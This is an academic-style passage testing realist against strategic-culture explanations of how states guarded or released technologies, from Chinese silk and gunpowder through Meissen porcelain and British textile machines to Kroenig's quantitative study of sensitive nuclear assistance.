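A government can take a middle course by revealing what a weapon does and concealing its technical details, as Holmes (2020) notes in *Article Review 145*. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that stealth aircraft worked while apparently feeding them false information about how. A CIA assessment in 1988 found no evidence of a Soviet system to counter them. In the cases that follow, a public demonstration on its own counts as guarding, because a televised rocket launch, for example, shows other countries that the rocket exists but not how to build it.

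Green and Long tested their argument on American antisubmarine warfare in the Cold War. They found support for it, but a study centred on one country can't show whether a state with another strategic culture would have revealed more or less.

### A worked example

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much room a realist account leaves for culture. Suppose a government is choosing between releasing a technology and guarding it. Let G be the gain from release, such as sales and influence, L the loss if the government's main rival gets the technology, and A the chance that the rival gets it even if it is guarded, by inventing, stealing or buying it elsewhere.

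If the government guards the technology, it expects to lose L × A. If it releases the technology, it gains G and loses L for certain. The difference between the two is

value of release = G − L(1 − A).

With G = 3 and L = 10, if the rival would almost certainly get the technology anyway (A = 0.9), the result is 3 − 10 × 0.1 = +2, and the government releases it. If the rival would probably not get it (A = 0.2), the result is 3 − 10 × 0.8 = −5, and the government guards it.

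If cultural bias is worth 1 point, a secretive government subtracts 1 from the value of release and an open one adds 1. The first result becomes +1 or +3 and the second −6 or −4, so neither decision changes. With these figures, the bias can change the decision only when A is between 0.6 and 0.8, where the value of release is within 1 point of zero. At A = 0.75, for example, the value of release is +0.5, so a secretive government guards the technology and an open one releases it.

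This result holds only if the bias is small. A bias of 6 points would reverse both decisions, and the arithmetic does not rule out a bias that large. Culture could also affect the estimates themselves. A government that regards every dispute as zero-sum might put L at 20 instead of 10. At A = 0.8, it would then value release at −1, while a less fearful government in the same position would value it at +1. To distinguish the two explanations, a forecaster needs estimates of L and A from outside the government, such as from foreign engineers.

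The same method covers selective sharing. Suppose A = 0.2, and that giving the technology to an ally would raise the rival's chance of getting it to 0.3, because the ally might leak it. The extra expected loss is 10 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 1. If the government gains 2 from sharing, its net gain is 1, whereas full release would leave it 5 worse off. If a careless ally raised the rival's chance to 0.5, the extra loss would be 3 and the government would do better to guard the technology. Realists should therefore expect leaders to share with allies that can keep a secret.

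For simplicity, the formula assumes a single rival that either gets the technology or does not, but guarding it usually delays a rival's access rather than preventing it. A five-year delay may matter a great deal in wartime but very little if the technology will be out of date in two years.

### How realism can be fitted afterwards

The previous section criticised cultural explanations that can account for anything. Realism has a similar weakness, because most states have several rivals and several friends, and an analyst who knows the outcome can choose whichever relationship explains it. In 1989, for example, Americans argued over sharing the software codes for the FSX, a fighter aircraft the United States and Japan were jointly developing. Japan was an ally against the Soviet Union and also a competitor in advanced technology. A realist could have cited the Soviet threat if Washington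 had shared everything, or Japanese competition if it had shared nothing.

This is an old complaint about realism as a whole. Vasquez (1997), in *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs*, objected that realists kept adding propositions to explain away failures and would not say what result would make them give up the theory. Legro and Moravcsik (1999), in *Is Anybody Still a Realist?*, thought realism still explained a good deal. But they found that many recent realists had kept only the assumptions that no authority stands above states and that states act rationally, which almost any theory could share, and had then explained outcomes by domestic preferences, beliefs and international institutions.

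Legro and Moravcsik object to calling an explanation realist when something other than material power explains the outcome, though they don't regard disagreement among realists as a fault in itself. They class strategic culture among theories of collective belief, and name Johnston's study of China as an example. By this standard, if a state guards a technology because its leaders wrongly think a neighbour is hostile, the case counts as evidence for theories of belief and against realism.

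Realists can avoid choosing inputs to fit the result by fixing them before looking at the decision. The main rival should be the state that military planners named as their chief adversary in documents from before the decision. An ally should be a country with a defence treaty already in force. Foreign availability should depend on who was already making the technology or was close to making it. If realists still need a threat they did not identify beforehand to explain the result, they should score the case as a miss.

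### Other explanations

Sometimes neither theory is right. Ding and Dafoe considered one alternative, company profit, as an explanation for the American limits on machine tool imports. The industry's many companies found it hard to organise and lobby, and its workers could fairly easily find other jobs. Ding and Dafoe concluded that security concerns were the main cause.

Bureaucratic politics is harder to detect from outside. A government's policy may result from a quarrel between ministries and services with their own interests. Many scholars have doubted that states act as coherent units, and a footnote in Grieco's article covers this large literature, including Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision*, on the Cuban missile crisis. The German navy, for example, began work on radar in the early 1930s and told the air force nothing. Two days after Britain declared war in 1939, German radar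 detected British bombers on their way, but no fighters took off to meet them. Neither Germany's strategic culture nor its position required the navy to keep radar from the air force. If policy changes when one ministry takes over from another, while threats and beliefs stay the same, bureaucratic politics is probably the cause.

Allied pressure can make a state's policy look like its own choice when it isn't. A small state may refuse to sell to a country it has no quarrel with because the larger ally that protects it objects to the sale. The refusal is then weak evidence about the small state's culture. A telling sign of allied pressure is that the small state's policy changes shortly after the ally's does.

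Technologies also differ in how easily a state can contain them. Stealth aircraft depend on knowledge held across large organisations, which rivals can't acquire by buying a licence, stealing blueprints or even kidnapping engineers, as Ding and Dafoe explain, citing Andrea and Mauro Gilli. A leader could keep such a technology from rivals for decades with little effort. A recipe or a simple tool may spread as soon as one traveller has seen it. Realists can fairly claim part of this explanation, since ease of containment affects how likely a rival is to get the technology anyway. But a technology that spreads against the government's wishes has not been released, so a case counts as release only if the government could have stopped the spread.

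### Scoring a case

Each case, from silk to AI models, needs the same four entries: what strategic culture predicted, what position predicted, what the state did once its policy settled, and whether the case is a within-state or a cross-state test. Where no record of a state's beliefs survives from before the decision, we have to use its reputation at the time, which is weaker evidence.

These are the main possible results, taking a state whose culture favours guarding:

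| Culture predicted | Position predicted | What the state did | How the case counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | Release | Release | For position |
| Guard | Release | Guard | For culture, unless inertia or another explanation fits better |
| Guard | Guard | Guard | For neither over the other |
| Guard | Release | Share selectively | Against both, unless one had named those partners |
| Guard | Guard | Release | Against both; look for company profit, bureaucratic politics or allied pressure |

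A within-state test compares one state before and after its position or threats change, assuming its culture stays the same. That assumption is weakest after a lost war or a revolution, which can change beliefs as well as position. A cross-state test compares states with different cultures in similar positions. Its weakness is that no two positions are identical. The comparison is best when both states have the same technology in the same decade and face the same rival.

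### Famous cases

The historical record is a biased sample of decisions about technology. People are more likely to remember a secret that was guarded for centuries and then stolen, because it makes a good story, than a government that let merchants sell a useful device abroad without much thought.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that states guarded 20 technologies out of 100 and let the other 80 spread, and that historians wrote about 10 of the guarded ones and 4 of the others. Someone who read all 14 accounts would find guarding in 71% of them, though the true figure is 20%. Successful secrecy distorts the record in the opposite direction. Westerners learned of CANOPY WING from the intelligence files of a state that no longer exists, and other programmes presumably remain unknown because no such file has turned up.

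Famous cases also tend to be easy tests. Ding and Dafoe distinguish between easy and hard tests in their study. They expected officials to call too many things strategic, since interest groups have good reason to encourage this, so finding examples was weak support for their framework. Finding things that officials had overlooked was a harder test. Similarly, a famous case of a great power guarding a weapon that its enemy lacked is an easy test for realism, and usually for a cultural theory too.

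Ding and Dafoe say they chose the rivalry between the United States and Japan because it left a rich record, it resembled today's rivalry with China, and enough time had passed to judge the decisions. Those are good reasons to study the case, but they do not make it typical. Ding and Dafoe also say the case illustrates their framework and does not prove that states which follow it become richer or stronger.

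Cases are best chosen by a rule that ignores the outcome, such as including every state able to export a given technology in a given period. Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* comes closer to this with a dataset of nuclear transfers. No such list of states exists for silk or gunpowder. Famous early cases can't show how often states guard their technology, but they can show whether a particular state changed its policy when its position changed.

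## Silk, gunpowder, porcelain and textile machines before 1850

The methods for making silk and porcelain were Chinese commercial secrets with little military use, so they were not dual-use technologies in the modern sense. How a state guarded them is evidence of how secretive it was in general. Gunpowder is the dual-use case from these centuries, because its main ingredient, saltpetre, also went into medicines and fireworks. Textile machines, like silk, were mainly of commercial value, although many British politicians believed that manufacturing paid for the navy.

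### The legend of the silkworm ban

In the popular story, China alone knew how to raise silkworms, and anyone who took the insects, their eggs or the seeds of the mulberry trees they feed on out of the country faced execution. History in the Margins' *From the Archives* (2025) gives this version and adds a sensible motive, that exporting cloth was more profitable than exporting the means of making it. City University of Hong Kong's *On the Road* also mentions capital punishment. The claim rests mostly on two old smuggling stories, one from Byzantium and one from Khotan, a kingdom on the southern edge of the Taklamakan desert.

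Procopius, who lived through the events, describes in *The Roman Silk Industry, c. 550* how monks arrived from India and offered to bring the Byzantine emperor Justinian the means of making silk. They had learned the craft in a place called Serinda. They said live worms would not survive the journey, but eggs would if covered with dung to keep them warm. Justinian promised a reward, and the monks fetched the eggs. Procopius mentions no Chinese law, guard or penalty. The obstacle in his account is Persia, the enemy from whom the Romans had to buy their silk.

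Later writers added details missing from Procopius. In *A History of the Byzantine Empire*, Vasilief writes that the smugglers evaded "the watchfulness of the Chinese inspectors". In City University's version, Justinian apparently hired Nestorian monks to smuggle silkworm eggs out of China, whereas in Procopius the monks approached the emperor and got the eggs from Serinda.

Serinda may not have been in China. Wu (2023), in *Mapping Byzantine Sericulture in the Global Transfer of Technology*, compares how different regions raised silkworms in the sixth century. A second Byzantine writer, Theophanes, says that a Persian brought the eggs in the hollow stem of a plant, and that the worms "grew wings". Wu takes this to mean that the moths broke out of their cocoons, which cuts the long thread into short pieces that have to be spun. Chinese farmers killed the insects before they emerged, with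 salt, sunlight or boiling water, to keep the thread whole. They also hatched the eggs in rooms heated by fire, not under dung. Indians used wild silkworms that did not eat mulberry leaves. Only Khotan and its neighbours are known to have raised mulberry silkworms without killing them, so Wu concludes that the eggs came from there.

This argument is ingenious but relies heavily on two words in Theophanes. Every silk farmer lets some moths emerge to lay the next year's eggs, and Theophanes may only have been describing that. Still, Khotan is at least as likely a source as China, and a Chinese ban could not have stopped monks from collecting eggs in Khotan.

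### The princess of Khotan

The second story does contain a ban. Xuanzang, a Chinese Buddhist monk who passed through Khotan in the seventh century, heard there how the kingdom had acquired silkworms. Aurel Stein retold the story in *Ancient Khotan*, which the Digital Silk Road Project has put online. The king of Khotan asked for silkworms from the Chinese ruler, who refused and had forbidden anyone to take silkworm eggs or mulberry seeds across the frontier. The king then asked for a Chinese princess in marriage and let her know that she would have no fine silk robes in Khotan unless she brought the means of making them. She hid the seeds and eggs in her headdress, which the frontier guards did not dare to search.

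Wu dates the arrival of silk farming in Khotan to before the third century CE, at least four centuries before Xuanzang wrote. City University puts the princess at around 440, which is too late, because archaeologists have found a cocoon near Khotan from before the fourth century. It is also unclear which ruler imposed the ban, because Xuanzang's "eastern kingdom" could be China or Loulan, a small desert state between China and Khotan.

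The story also explained a Buddhist rule that Khotan's farmers still followed. According to Xuanzang, the new queen had a decree carved in stone that forbade them to kill silkworms. *The Silk Princess Narrative*, a 2021 Columbia University dissertation, studies the story as a narrative about Khotan's religious identity. A painted panel found near Khotan shows an attendant pointing at the princess's headdress, according to Stein, whose description the Digital Silk Road Project has digitised. The panel dates from the eighth century, so it proves only that people there knew the story well, and even the story contains no mention of a death penalty.

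Silkworms had meanwhile gone east without any known smuggling. City University says that Chinese emigrants had taken silk farming to Korea by the end of the third century BCE, and that Japan had it by the third century CE. Ban Gu, who wrote the official history of the Han dynasty in the first century CE, credits the Chinese sage Jizi with teaching the Koreans to raise silkworms. This story is probably a legend too, but Ban Gu plainly approves of what Jizi did, which is hard to reconcile with a long tradition of treating the silkworm as a state secret.

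### What Chinese law restricted

The law code of the Tang dynasty (618 to 907) is the oldest Chinese code to survive in full. Fong (2021), in *Law, Subjecthood, and State Control in Early Tang (618-755)*, translates the code's article on the frontier. A private person who crossed the border faced two years of penal servitude. Illicit trade with foreigners brought two and a half years if the goods were worth more than about 30 centimetres of silk cloth, which served as a measure of value. The penalty rose with the value of the goods, up to banishment for life with labour. Anyone who gave restricted weapons to foreigners faced strangling, but the article doesn't mention silkworms.

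Selling silkworm eggs abroad would therefore have been a crime for a Tang subject, but so would selling combs. Xuanzang had broken the same law by leaving for India without permission, and he asked the emperor for a pardon when he returned seventeen years later.

The Tang restricted trade in silk cloth and thread, which is almost the reverse of the legend that China executed people for exporting silkworms. An edict of 714, preserved in a tenth-century collection of government documents called the *Tang huiyao*, barred people from trading several kinds of silk cloth, silk thread, yak tails, pearls, gold and iron with foreigners. These are finished goods and materials, not the means of production. The court wanted silk for its own diplomacy. *Silk Trade and Gongxian Tribute System under the Tang Dynasty* (Iwami 2009) cites an imperial letter of 724 that sent 2,000 bolts to the king of Silla,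 in Korea. Wu describes a mural in Samarkand of Chinese envoys bringing gifts to the city's king in the mid-seventh century, one of them holding strings of cocoons. Cocoons need not contain live insects, but they would be a surprising gift if exporting silkworms were punishable by death.

The legal evidence is weak because it is late. By the seventh century Khotan, Korea and Japan all had silkworms, so a realist would not expect the Tang to ban their export even if an earlier dynasty had done so. Little of the earlier law survives. Bamboo slips buried in 186 BCE at Zhangjiashan, in central China, include rules on what people could take through the passes around the capital region. These restrict gold, bronze and horses but not silkworms, though the slips cover only a small part of Han law.

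Some invented numbers can illustrate how to weigh the evidence. Suppose a smuggling story had an 80% chance of surviving if some eastern ruler really banned the export of silkworms, and a 50% chance if none did, since a princess hiding eggs in her hair is a good story either way. The story would then move even odds to 1.6 to 1 in favour of a ban. Suppose also that there was a 60% chance that the surviving laws wouldn't mention a ban if there was one, and a 95% chance if there wasn't. The odds then fall to 1.6 × 0.60 ÷ 0.95 = 1.01, or about even. These are the odds that any eastern kingdom ever banned the export of silkworms. The popular claim, that China kept up a death penalty for centuries, is more specific, and there is no good evidence for it.

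Getting silkworm eggs did not give Byzantium a silk industry. Wu finds no solid evidence of silk farming there before the eleventh century, and the empire still relied on imported raw silk until at least the tenth. Feltham (2009), in *Justinian and the International Silk Trade*, also rejects the older view of a dominant China and a passive Byzantium, and stresses the role of the Sogdians, merchants from the region around Samarkand. China kept much of its advantage because silk production needs mulberry groves and skilled labour, which could not be smuggled out like eggs.

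### Gunpowder under the Song

In 1044 officials of the Song dynasty finished the *Wujing Zongyao*, a military encyclopedia that the emperor had ordered. It contains the earliest known recipes for gunpowder used in weapons, which were two kinds of bomb and a ball that gave off poisonous smoke. Saltpetre made up at most about half of these mixtures, compared with about three quarters in later gunpowder, so they burned fiercely but exploded weakly.

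The book that recorded the recipes was for the state's own use. The court kept the original in the imperial library and gave out a limited number of copies. According to an eleventh-century description of the arsenal at Kaifeng, the capital, workers in its gunpowder shop and other workshops had to learn their instructions by heart and were forbidden to pass them on.

The Song also controlled the ingredients of gunpowder. According to Joseph Needham, the British historian of Chinese science, they forbade people in two northern frontier provinces to sell saltpetre or sulphur to foreigners in 1067, and banned private trade in either substance in 1076. The ingredients were probably easier to control than the recipe, which a spy could memorise, because an army needed tons of them. The Song were short of sulphur, and in 1084 the court ordered officials to buy some 300 tons from Japanese merchants.

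The Song were weaker than the Tang and faced two hostile states, the Liao to the north and the Xixia to the north-west. According to a University of Pittsburgh teaching text (2021), they paid both in silk and other goods to keep the peace. The ban of 1076 came at the end of a two-year border dispute with the Liao. Both theories predict that the Song would guard the technology. Johnston's study of Chinese strategy found a tradition that sees enemies as zero-sum opponents, and realism predicts guarding from the location of the Song's hostile neighbours alone.

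The controls failed when the frontier collapsed and the Jurchens, who had already destroyed the Liao, captured Kaifeng in 1127 with its arsenals and many of its craftsmen. A century later, their descendants threw iron-cased gunpowder bombs at the Mongols from the walls of the same city.

### Firearms in Ming China, Korea and Southeast Asia

Chinese armies had metal guns by the time the Ming dynasty took power in 1368. The Ming law code punished private exports of silk cloth, copper coins and horses with a hundred strokes of the heavy stick, and exports of weapons with strangling. The emperors also worried about leaks within the army. According to the official Ming history, two commanders on the Mongol frontier set up their own gun workshop in 1441, and the emperor closed it because he feared the technique might get out.

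The Ming treated Korea differently. In the 1370s Japanese pirates were raiding the coasts of both countries, and the Korean king asked the Ming for gunpowder. The founding emperor refused at first, then relented. According to the Korean record *Goryeosa*, he told the Koreans to send their own saltpetre and sulphur, which the Ming would mix for them. This was selective sharing, since Korea would get the powder but not the method for making it.

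A Korean official called Choe Mu-seon nevertheless befriended a Chinese saltpetre maker living in Korea and learned the method from him, and in 1377 the court opened an office to make firearms. Korea in turn guarded what it had learned. In the 1420s officials proposed to stop making saltpetre in coastal districts so that the Japanese would not learn how, and King Sejong treated a gunnery manual of 1448 as a state secret.

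*Military Technology Transfers from Ming China* (Sun Laichen, 2003) traces how Ming gun technology spread south through war and desertion. In the 1390s a soldier who had deserted from a frontier garrison in Yunnan made guns for the Maw Shans, a people on the border of what is now Myanmar, and their ruler honoured him above his own chiefs. The Ming invaded Dai Viet, in northern Vietnam, in 1406 and held it for twenty years. Vietnamese rebels captured Ming guns and Ming soldiers who knew how to use them, and by 1427 they had driven the Chinese out. In 1471 Dai Viet used firearms to crush its southern neighbour, Champa. The Ming also learned from the Vietnamese, taking a captured prince to Beijing to make guns for them.

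These transfers don't count as release, because the Ming were trying to prevent them, but the rules achieved little once an army was fighting abroad.

### Whether the controls followed threats

A realist can point out that Chinese controls were strictest towards the strongest enemies. The Song aimed theirs at the northern frontier, and the Ming closed a workshop facing the Mongols while offering gunpowder to a neighbour that shared an enemy with them. Korea, which had learned much from China, hid gunpowder technology from Japan for the same reason.

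The Tang and the Ming, whose codes were some seven centuries apart, both made exporting weapons a capital crime. A believer in strategic culture might see this as a lasting Chinese habit, but Charlemagne's court, which had no connection to China and held very different beliefs, adopted much the same policy. *Emporial Embargoes* reproduces the rules the court issued in 805 for merchants trading with the Slavs. The merchants could not sell weapons or mail coats, and one caught with them lost all his goods, part of which went to whoever had discovered him. Tang rules also rewarded informers, with half of any illicitly traded goods.

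Governments also feared their own subjects, which is a difficulty for the realist explanation. The 1076 order that Needham cites banned all private trade, not only trade with enemies, and Ming law forbade private people to own guns. Under the Qing dynasty, which replaced the Ming in 1644, foreign threats had receded by the late eighteenth century. Taniguchi, in a Japanese article on the private making and selling of gunpowder in the mid-Qing period, says that the state was still supposed to control gunpowder and firearms strictly, and shows that people made and hoarded them anyway. Controls that outlast the foreign threat are probably aimed at rebels, and neither theory focuses on internal rebellion.

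The two best-known general histories explain why states improved their guns. Kenneth Chase argues in *Firearms* (2003) that early guns were of little use against nomads on horseback, so states that mainly fought nomads, as China did, had less reason to develop them. Tonio Andrade, in *The Gunpowder Age* (2016), thinks development depended on how often a state fought serious wars. Chinese gunnery advanced quickly under the Song and early Ming, and again from the sixteenth century, when the Ming copied Portuguese guns. It fell behind Europe's during the long Qing peace. Andrade uses this record to argue against the old idea that Confucian culture made the Chinese bad at war, since that culture was present throughout. It is a good within-state argument, but it concerns how states made weapons rather than whether they shared them.

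### Porcelain in Jingdezhen and Meissen

The city of Jingdezhen, in southern China, made most of the porcelain that Europeans bought. In 1712 François Xavier d'Entrecolles, a French Jesuit missionary with converts among the potters, sent home a long letter on how they worked. He described the two essential materials, a crushed stone that melts in the kiln and a white clay called kaolin that holds the shape. A second letter in 1722 added details about glazes and colours. His informants were amused that some foreigners had taken the stone home without the clay, which a potter compared to trying to make a body out of flesh with no bones.

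D'Entrecolles reported that strangers had to sleep on their boats unless a resident of the city vouched for them. He explained the rule as a way of keeping order in a rich town full of things to steal, although it sounds like a secrecy measure.

The methods were already in print in Chinese. In 1637 a minor official named Song Yingxing published *Tiangong Kaiwu*, an illustrated book on crafts. *Tiangong Kaiwu* explains that porcelain needs clays from two different hills and describes the stages of making a cup, up to the kiln. It also covers how to raise silkworms, reel their thread, and make gunpowder and cannon. A Japanese publisher reprinted the book in 1771. There is no sign that Ming officials tried to stop Song, though they may never have considered whether porcelain was worth protecting.

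Saxony, in eastern Germany, closely guarded its method of making porcelain. Its ruler, Augustus the Strong, had spent a fortune on Asian porcelain. In 1701 he detained Johann Friedrich Böttger, a young alchemist who had claimed he could make gold, and Böttger's captors eventually set him to work on porcelain instead. By 1708 Böttger had managed to make it. Augustus opened a factory in 1710 in the castle at Meissen, where workers were easy to watch, and kept Böttger in custody until 1714.

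Meissen kept the secret of making porcelain for less than ten years. Claudius du Paquier, who was starting a factory in Vienna, hired the gilder Christoph Hunger from Meissen in 1717 and then Samuel Stöltzel, who knew the clay and the kilns. The factory was soon making porcelain. Stöltzel fell out with du Paquier over money and spoiled the Viennese materials before returning to Meissen in 1720. He brought a gifted painter with him as a peace offering, and Meissen took him back.

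Saxony locked up the inventor of its porcelain while China left its own lead unguarded, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the Chinese were unusually secretive. A simple realism also has trouble explaining the difference, because both states led their markets. A realist can reply that Saxony's rivals were a few days' ride away and already had good kilns, while Jingdezhen's European competitors were on the other side of the world and knew very little. That is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if there were a record of a Chinese official making this calculation.

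Making true porcelain required kaolin as well as the recipe. D'Entrecolles's first letter describing the process was in print by 1717, but the French royal factory at Sèvres could not make true porcelain until prospectors found kaolin near Limoges in 1768.

### British textile machines

Of the four cases, Britain's laws are the best documented, largely thanks to the historian David Jeremy's *Damming the Flood* (1977). In 1719, after French and Russian agents had recruited British watchmakers and metalworkers, Parliament made it a crime to entice a skilled worker abroad, punishable by a £100 fine and three months in prison. A worker who ignored an official warning to come home within six months lost the right to inherit property in Britain. In 1750 Parliament raised the penalties for recruiters to £500 per worker and a year in prison. It also banned exports of tools for making woollens and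 silk that year, adding cotton and linen machinery in 1774 and models and plans in 1781.

Britain had earlier acquired technology that such laws were meant to protect. Around 1717 John Lombe brought back the design of water-powered silk-twisting machines from Piedmont, in northern Italy, which was trying to keep it secret. His half-brother Thomas patented the machines and built a mill at Derby. When the patent ran out in 1732, Parliament paid Thomas £14,000 and had him supply models so that other British manufacturers could copy the machines. Within a single lifetime, Britain was copying foreign designs in industries where it lagged and jailing people for exporting its own designs in industries where it led.

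The British bans were hard to enforce. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had been apprenticed to a partner of Richard Arkwright, the leading maker of cotton-spinning machines, sailed for New York dressed as a farm labourer. He carried no drawings, but he rebuilt the machines from memory in Rhode Island and had them running within about a year. The American government was happy to encourage this. In 1791 Alexander Hamilton, the treasury secretary, proposed rewarding people who imported foreign machines, and noted that other countries forbade their export. Smugglers also took British machines apart and hid the pieces among other goods, where customs officers often couldn't identify them.

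Parliament lifted the ban on artisans emigrating in 1824. From 1825 the Board of Trade, the ministry for commerce, could license machinery exports case by case. It allowed many kinds but still refused the main spinning machines. In 1843 William Gladstone, then the Board's president, took the repeal of the remaining limits on machinery exports through the House of Commons.

Britain still led the world in cotton when it repealed the ban in 1843, so a realist who looked only at that lead would have expected the ban to stay. Foreign availability explains the repeal better. By then Belgian, French and American workshops were making good machines, often with the help of British emigrants, and the ban mostly reduced British machine makers' sales. Lobbying and the spread of free-trade beliefs could also explain the timing. Machine makers lobbied for repeal, while many cotton manufacturers lobbied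 against it because they did not want foreign competitors to have the best equipment. Belief in free trade was spreading among British politicians, who repealed the tariffs on imported grain three years later. If that belief counts as culture, it changed at about the same time as Britain's position, so their effects can't be separated in this case. But beliefs about trade are not beliefs about force, so they are not really strategic culture.

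### The scores

For China, "culture" in the table mainly means its reputation for secrecy. There is no usable forecast for Saxony or Britain, because nobody seems to have worked out what either country's strategic culture implied for its trade secrets.

| Case | Culture predicted | Position predicted | What the state did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silk, Han to Tang | Guard | Guard while China alone had silkworms | Unknown for the period that matters | No score |
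| Gunpowder, Song | Guard | Guard | Guarded | Neither gains |
| Gunpowder, Ming | Guard | Guard from enemies, share with allies | Guarded, but offered powder to Korea | Slightly for position |
| Porcelain, China | Guard | Guard | Let a book on it circulate | Against both |
| Porcelain, Saxony | No forecast | Guard | Guarded | For position, but an easy test |
| Textile machines, Britain | No forecast | Guard, then release as foreigners caught up | Guarded, then released | For position, with other causes possible |

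Position predicts these cases slightly better than culture does. The British case is the only strong within-state test, and the comparison between Jingdezhen and Meissen is a poor cross-state one, because the two governments were not equally aware that they had something to protect. One might also have predicted the Ming gift from culture, because Korea paid tribute to the Ming and Chinese tradition held that an emperor should be generous to loyal tributaries.

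The thin evidence is the biggest problem where a state did nothing. A ban leaves a text, and sometimes a record of a trial, but a government that considered a ban and rejected it may leave no more trace than one that never considered it. The difference matters for testing both theories. If Ming ministers discussed porcelain and chose openness, any prediction that they would guard it was wrong. If the subject never came up, there was no decision to predict, and the "Against both" in the table is too harsh.

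The records also rarely explain why officials imposed a ban. Johnston could test his account of Ming strategy because hundreds of officials' memorials about the Mongols survive. For saltpetre, mostly only the orders survive, so historians have to infer motives by comparing the dates of the bans with the dates of the wars. By that method, a ban meant to disarm bandits would look much the same as one meant to weaken the Liao.

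## Nuclear technology since 1945

Nuclear technology is far better documented than silk or gunpowder. Ministers debated it in writing, several countries have opened their archives, and political scientists have compiled lists of transfers and used them to test their theories.

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium's rarer isotope, which splits more easily. A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel and extracts the plutonium. Both kinds of plant also have civilian uses, making or recycling fuel for power stations. A government can sell reactors but refuse to sell these plants, and most suppliers eventually adopted roughly that policy. The puzzling cases are those in which a state supplied the plants, or even a weapon design.

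### Kroenig's study of suppliers

In *Exporting the Bomb* (2009), an article that later became a book, the American political scientist Matthew Kroenig asked why a state would do this. Kroenig counts three kinds of help as sensitive nuclear assistance: help in designing or building a weapon, the supply of significant quantities of weapons-grade uranium or plutonium, and help in building enrichment or reprocessing plants that could make them. Reactors don't count, nor do uranium mining, fuel services, scientific exchanges, or the aircraft and missiles that carry a bomb. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, a companion paper about the recipients, lists the cases that at least two sources confirm:

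| Supplier | Recipients and the year help began |
|---|---|
| Soviet Union | China (1958) |
| France | Israel (1959), Japan (1971), Pakistan (1974), Taiwan (1975), Egypt (1980) |
| Italy | Iraq (1976) |
| West Germany | Brazil (1979) |
| China | Pakistan (1981), Iran (1984), Algeria (1986) |
| Pakistan | Iran (1987), Libya (1997), North Korea (1997) |

The study of suppliers covers 1951 to 2000. The possible suppliers are states that had nuclear weapons or had mastered part of the fuel cycle, and the possible recipients are all states without nuclear weapons, according to IGERT's *Understanding Why Nuclear States Provide Sensitive Nuclear Assistance*, a summary by the graduate programme in which Kroenig trained. The unit of analysis is a pair of states in one year, so France and Israel in 1959 are one observation and France and Israel in 1960 are another. For each observation Kroenig recorded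 whether the first state gave the second sensitive assistance. He then used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of a yes, in a version designed for very rare events. In outline,

odds of a transfer = e^(a + b₁ × supplier's relative power + b₂ × common enemy + b₃ × dependence on a superpower + other factors).

Here e is about 2.718, and the analyst estimates a and each b from the data. A factor with a negative b makes a transfer less likely.

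Kroenig found that the more powerful a state is relative to a potential recipient, the less likely it is to help that country get nuclear weapons. Kroenig counts a state as powerful if it could invade the recipient. Once the recipient had the bomb, such a state could no longer safely attack or threaten it, and its promises to protect others would be less credible. A state too weak to invade wouldn't face these losses, and may even gain if the recipient's bomb constrains a stronger rival.

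States are more likely to give nuclear help to a country with which they share an enemy, so b₂ is positive. b₃ is negative because superpowers dislike proliferation anywhere and press the states that depend on them for protection not to contribute to it. Good Authority's *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008), a post on a political science website, adds that economic motives mattered little and that members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to supply. All three main results fit the realist idea that states worry about relative gains.

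These effects multiply a very small probability. With about ten possible suppliers and 130 possible recipients, there are 1,300 pairs a year and 65,000 observations over fifty years. Only 14 supplying relationships began in that time, or about one for every 4,600 observations. If a common enemy made a transfer ten times as likely, the chance for such a pair in any year would still be about one in 460. Someone who always forecast "no transfer" would nearly always be right. The model can help an analyst decide which pairs of states to watch, but it gives little idea of when a transfer will happen.

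In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig tested whether sensitive nuclear assistance made countries more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, using data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. Nine countries acquired them in that period, and three of the nine (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received such assistance. Kroenig used a Cox proportional hazards model to estimate how assistance changed a country's yearly risk of acquiring the bomb. A recipient's risk was about eight times that of a similar country without help, an increase of 711%. Among the 18 countries actively pursuing a weapon, the increase was 338%. When Kroenig compared recipients only with the most similar non-recipients, it was more than 1,200%.

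The figures come from only nine events, so they are imprecise. The standard error of 0.641 gives a 95% range of roughly 2.3 to 28 for the multiplier. Among the countries pursuing a weapon, the range starts at about 1.1, so the help may have made little difference to them. Still, Kroenig got similar results when he left out China, Israel and Pakistan one at a time. Industrial capacity mattered more than assistance, multiplying the risk by about thirty, and six of the nine countries got the bomb without any sensitive assistance. Refusing to help may therefore only delay an industrial country but matter a great deal for a poor one.

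### Few cases and a narrow definition

Leon Sigal, in a 2011 review of Kroenig's book, objected that there are very few cases of proliferation and that Kroenig's definitions leave even fewer. With 14 relationships, reclassifying two or three could change the result. *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (Montgomery and Sagan 2009) makes similar criticisms of the whole field. The dates on which nuclear programmes began and ended are often ambiguous, and researchers seldom check whether other plausible dates would give different results. They also tend to omit prestige and bureaucratic power, which are hard to measure. Mark Bell later tested many theories of proliferation on unseen cases, with mostly disappointing results. Kaplow (2024), in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation*, argues that the causes may have changed over time, because the technology is now easier to get and the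 treaties against proliferation did not exist in 1945. If so, a model fitted to the years before 2000 may predict poorly today.

The narrow definition also leaves out transfers that mattered. The table omits India, although the plutonium for its 1974 test came from a research reactor supplied by Canada, with heavy water from the United States. France sold Iraq the Osirak reactor, which Iraq planned to use to make plutonium secretly, according to *Preventing Illegal Exports*. Israel thought the reactor dangerous enough to bomb in 1981, but the table counts only Italy's reprocessing help to Iraq. It also omits Britain's part in the Manhattan Project. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a 2012 review of Kroenig, notes that the Americans essentially accepted that this work would lead to a British bomb.

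Such omissions probably make the theory look stronger than it is, because they remove cases in which a powerful state helped a weaker one. But the definition is reasonable, because dozens of countries have owned research reactors without trying to build a bomb, and counting every reactor would obscure the cases in which the supplier must have known its help could be used to build one.

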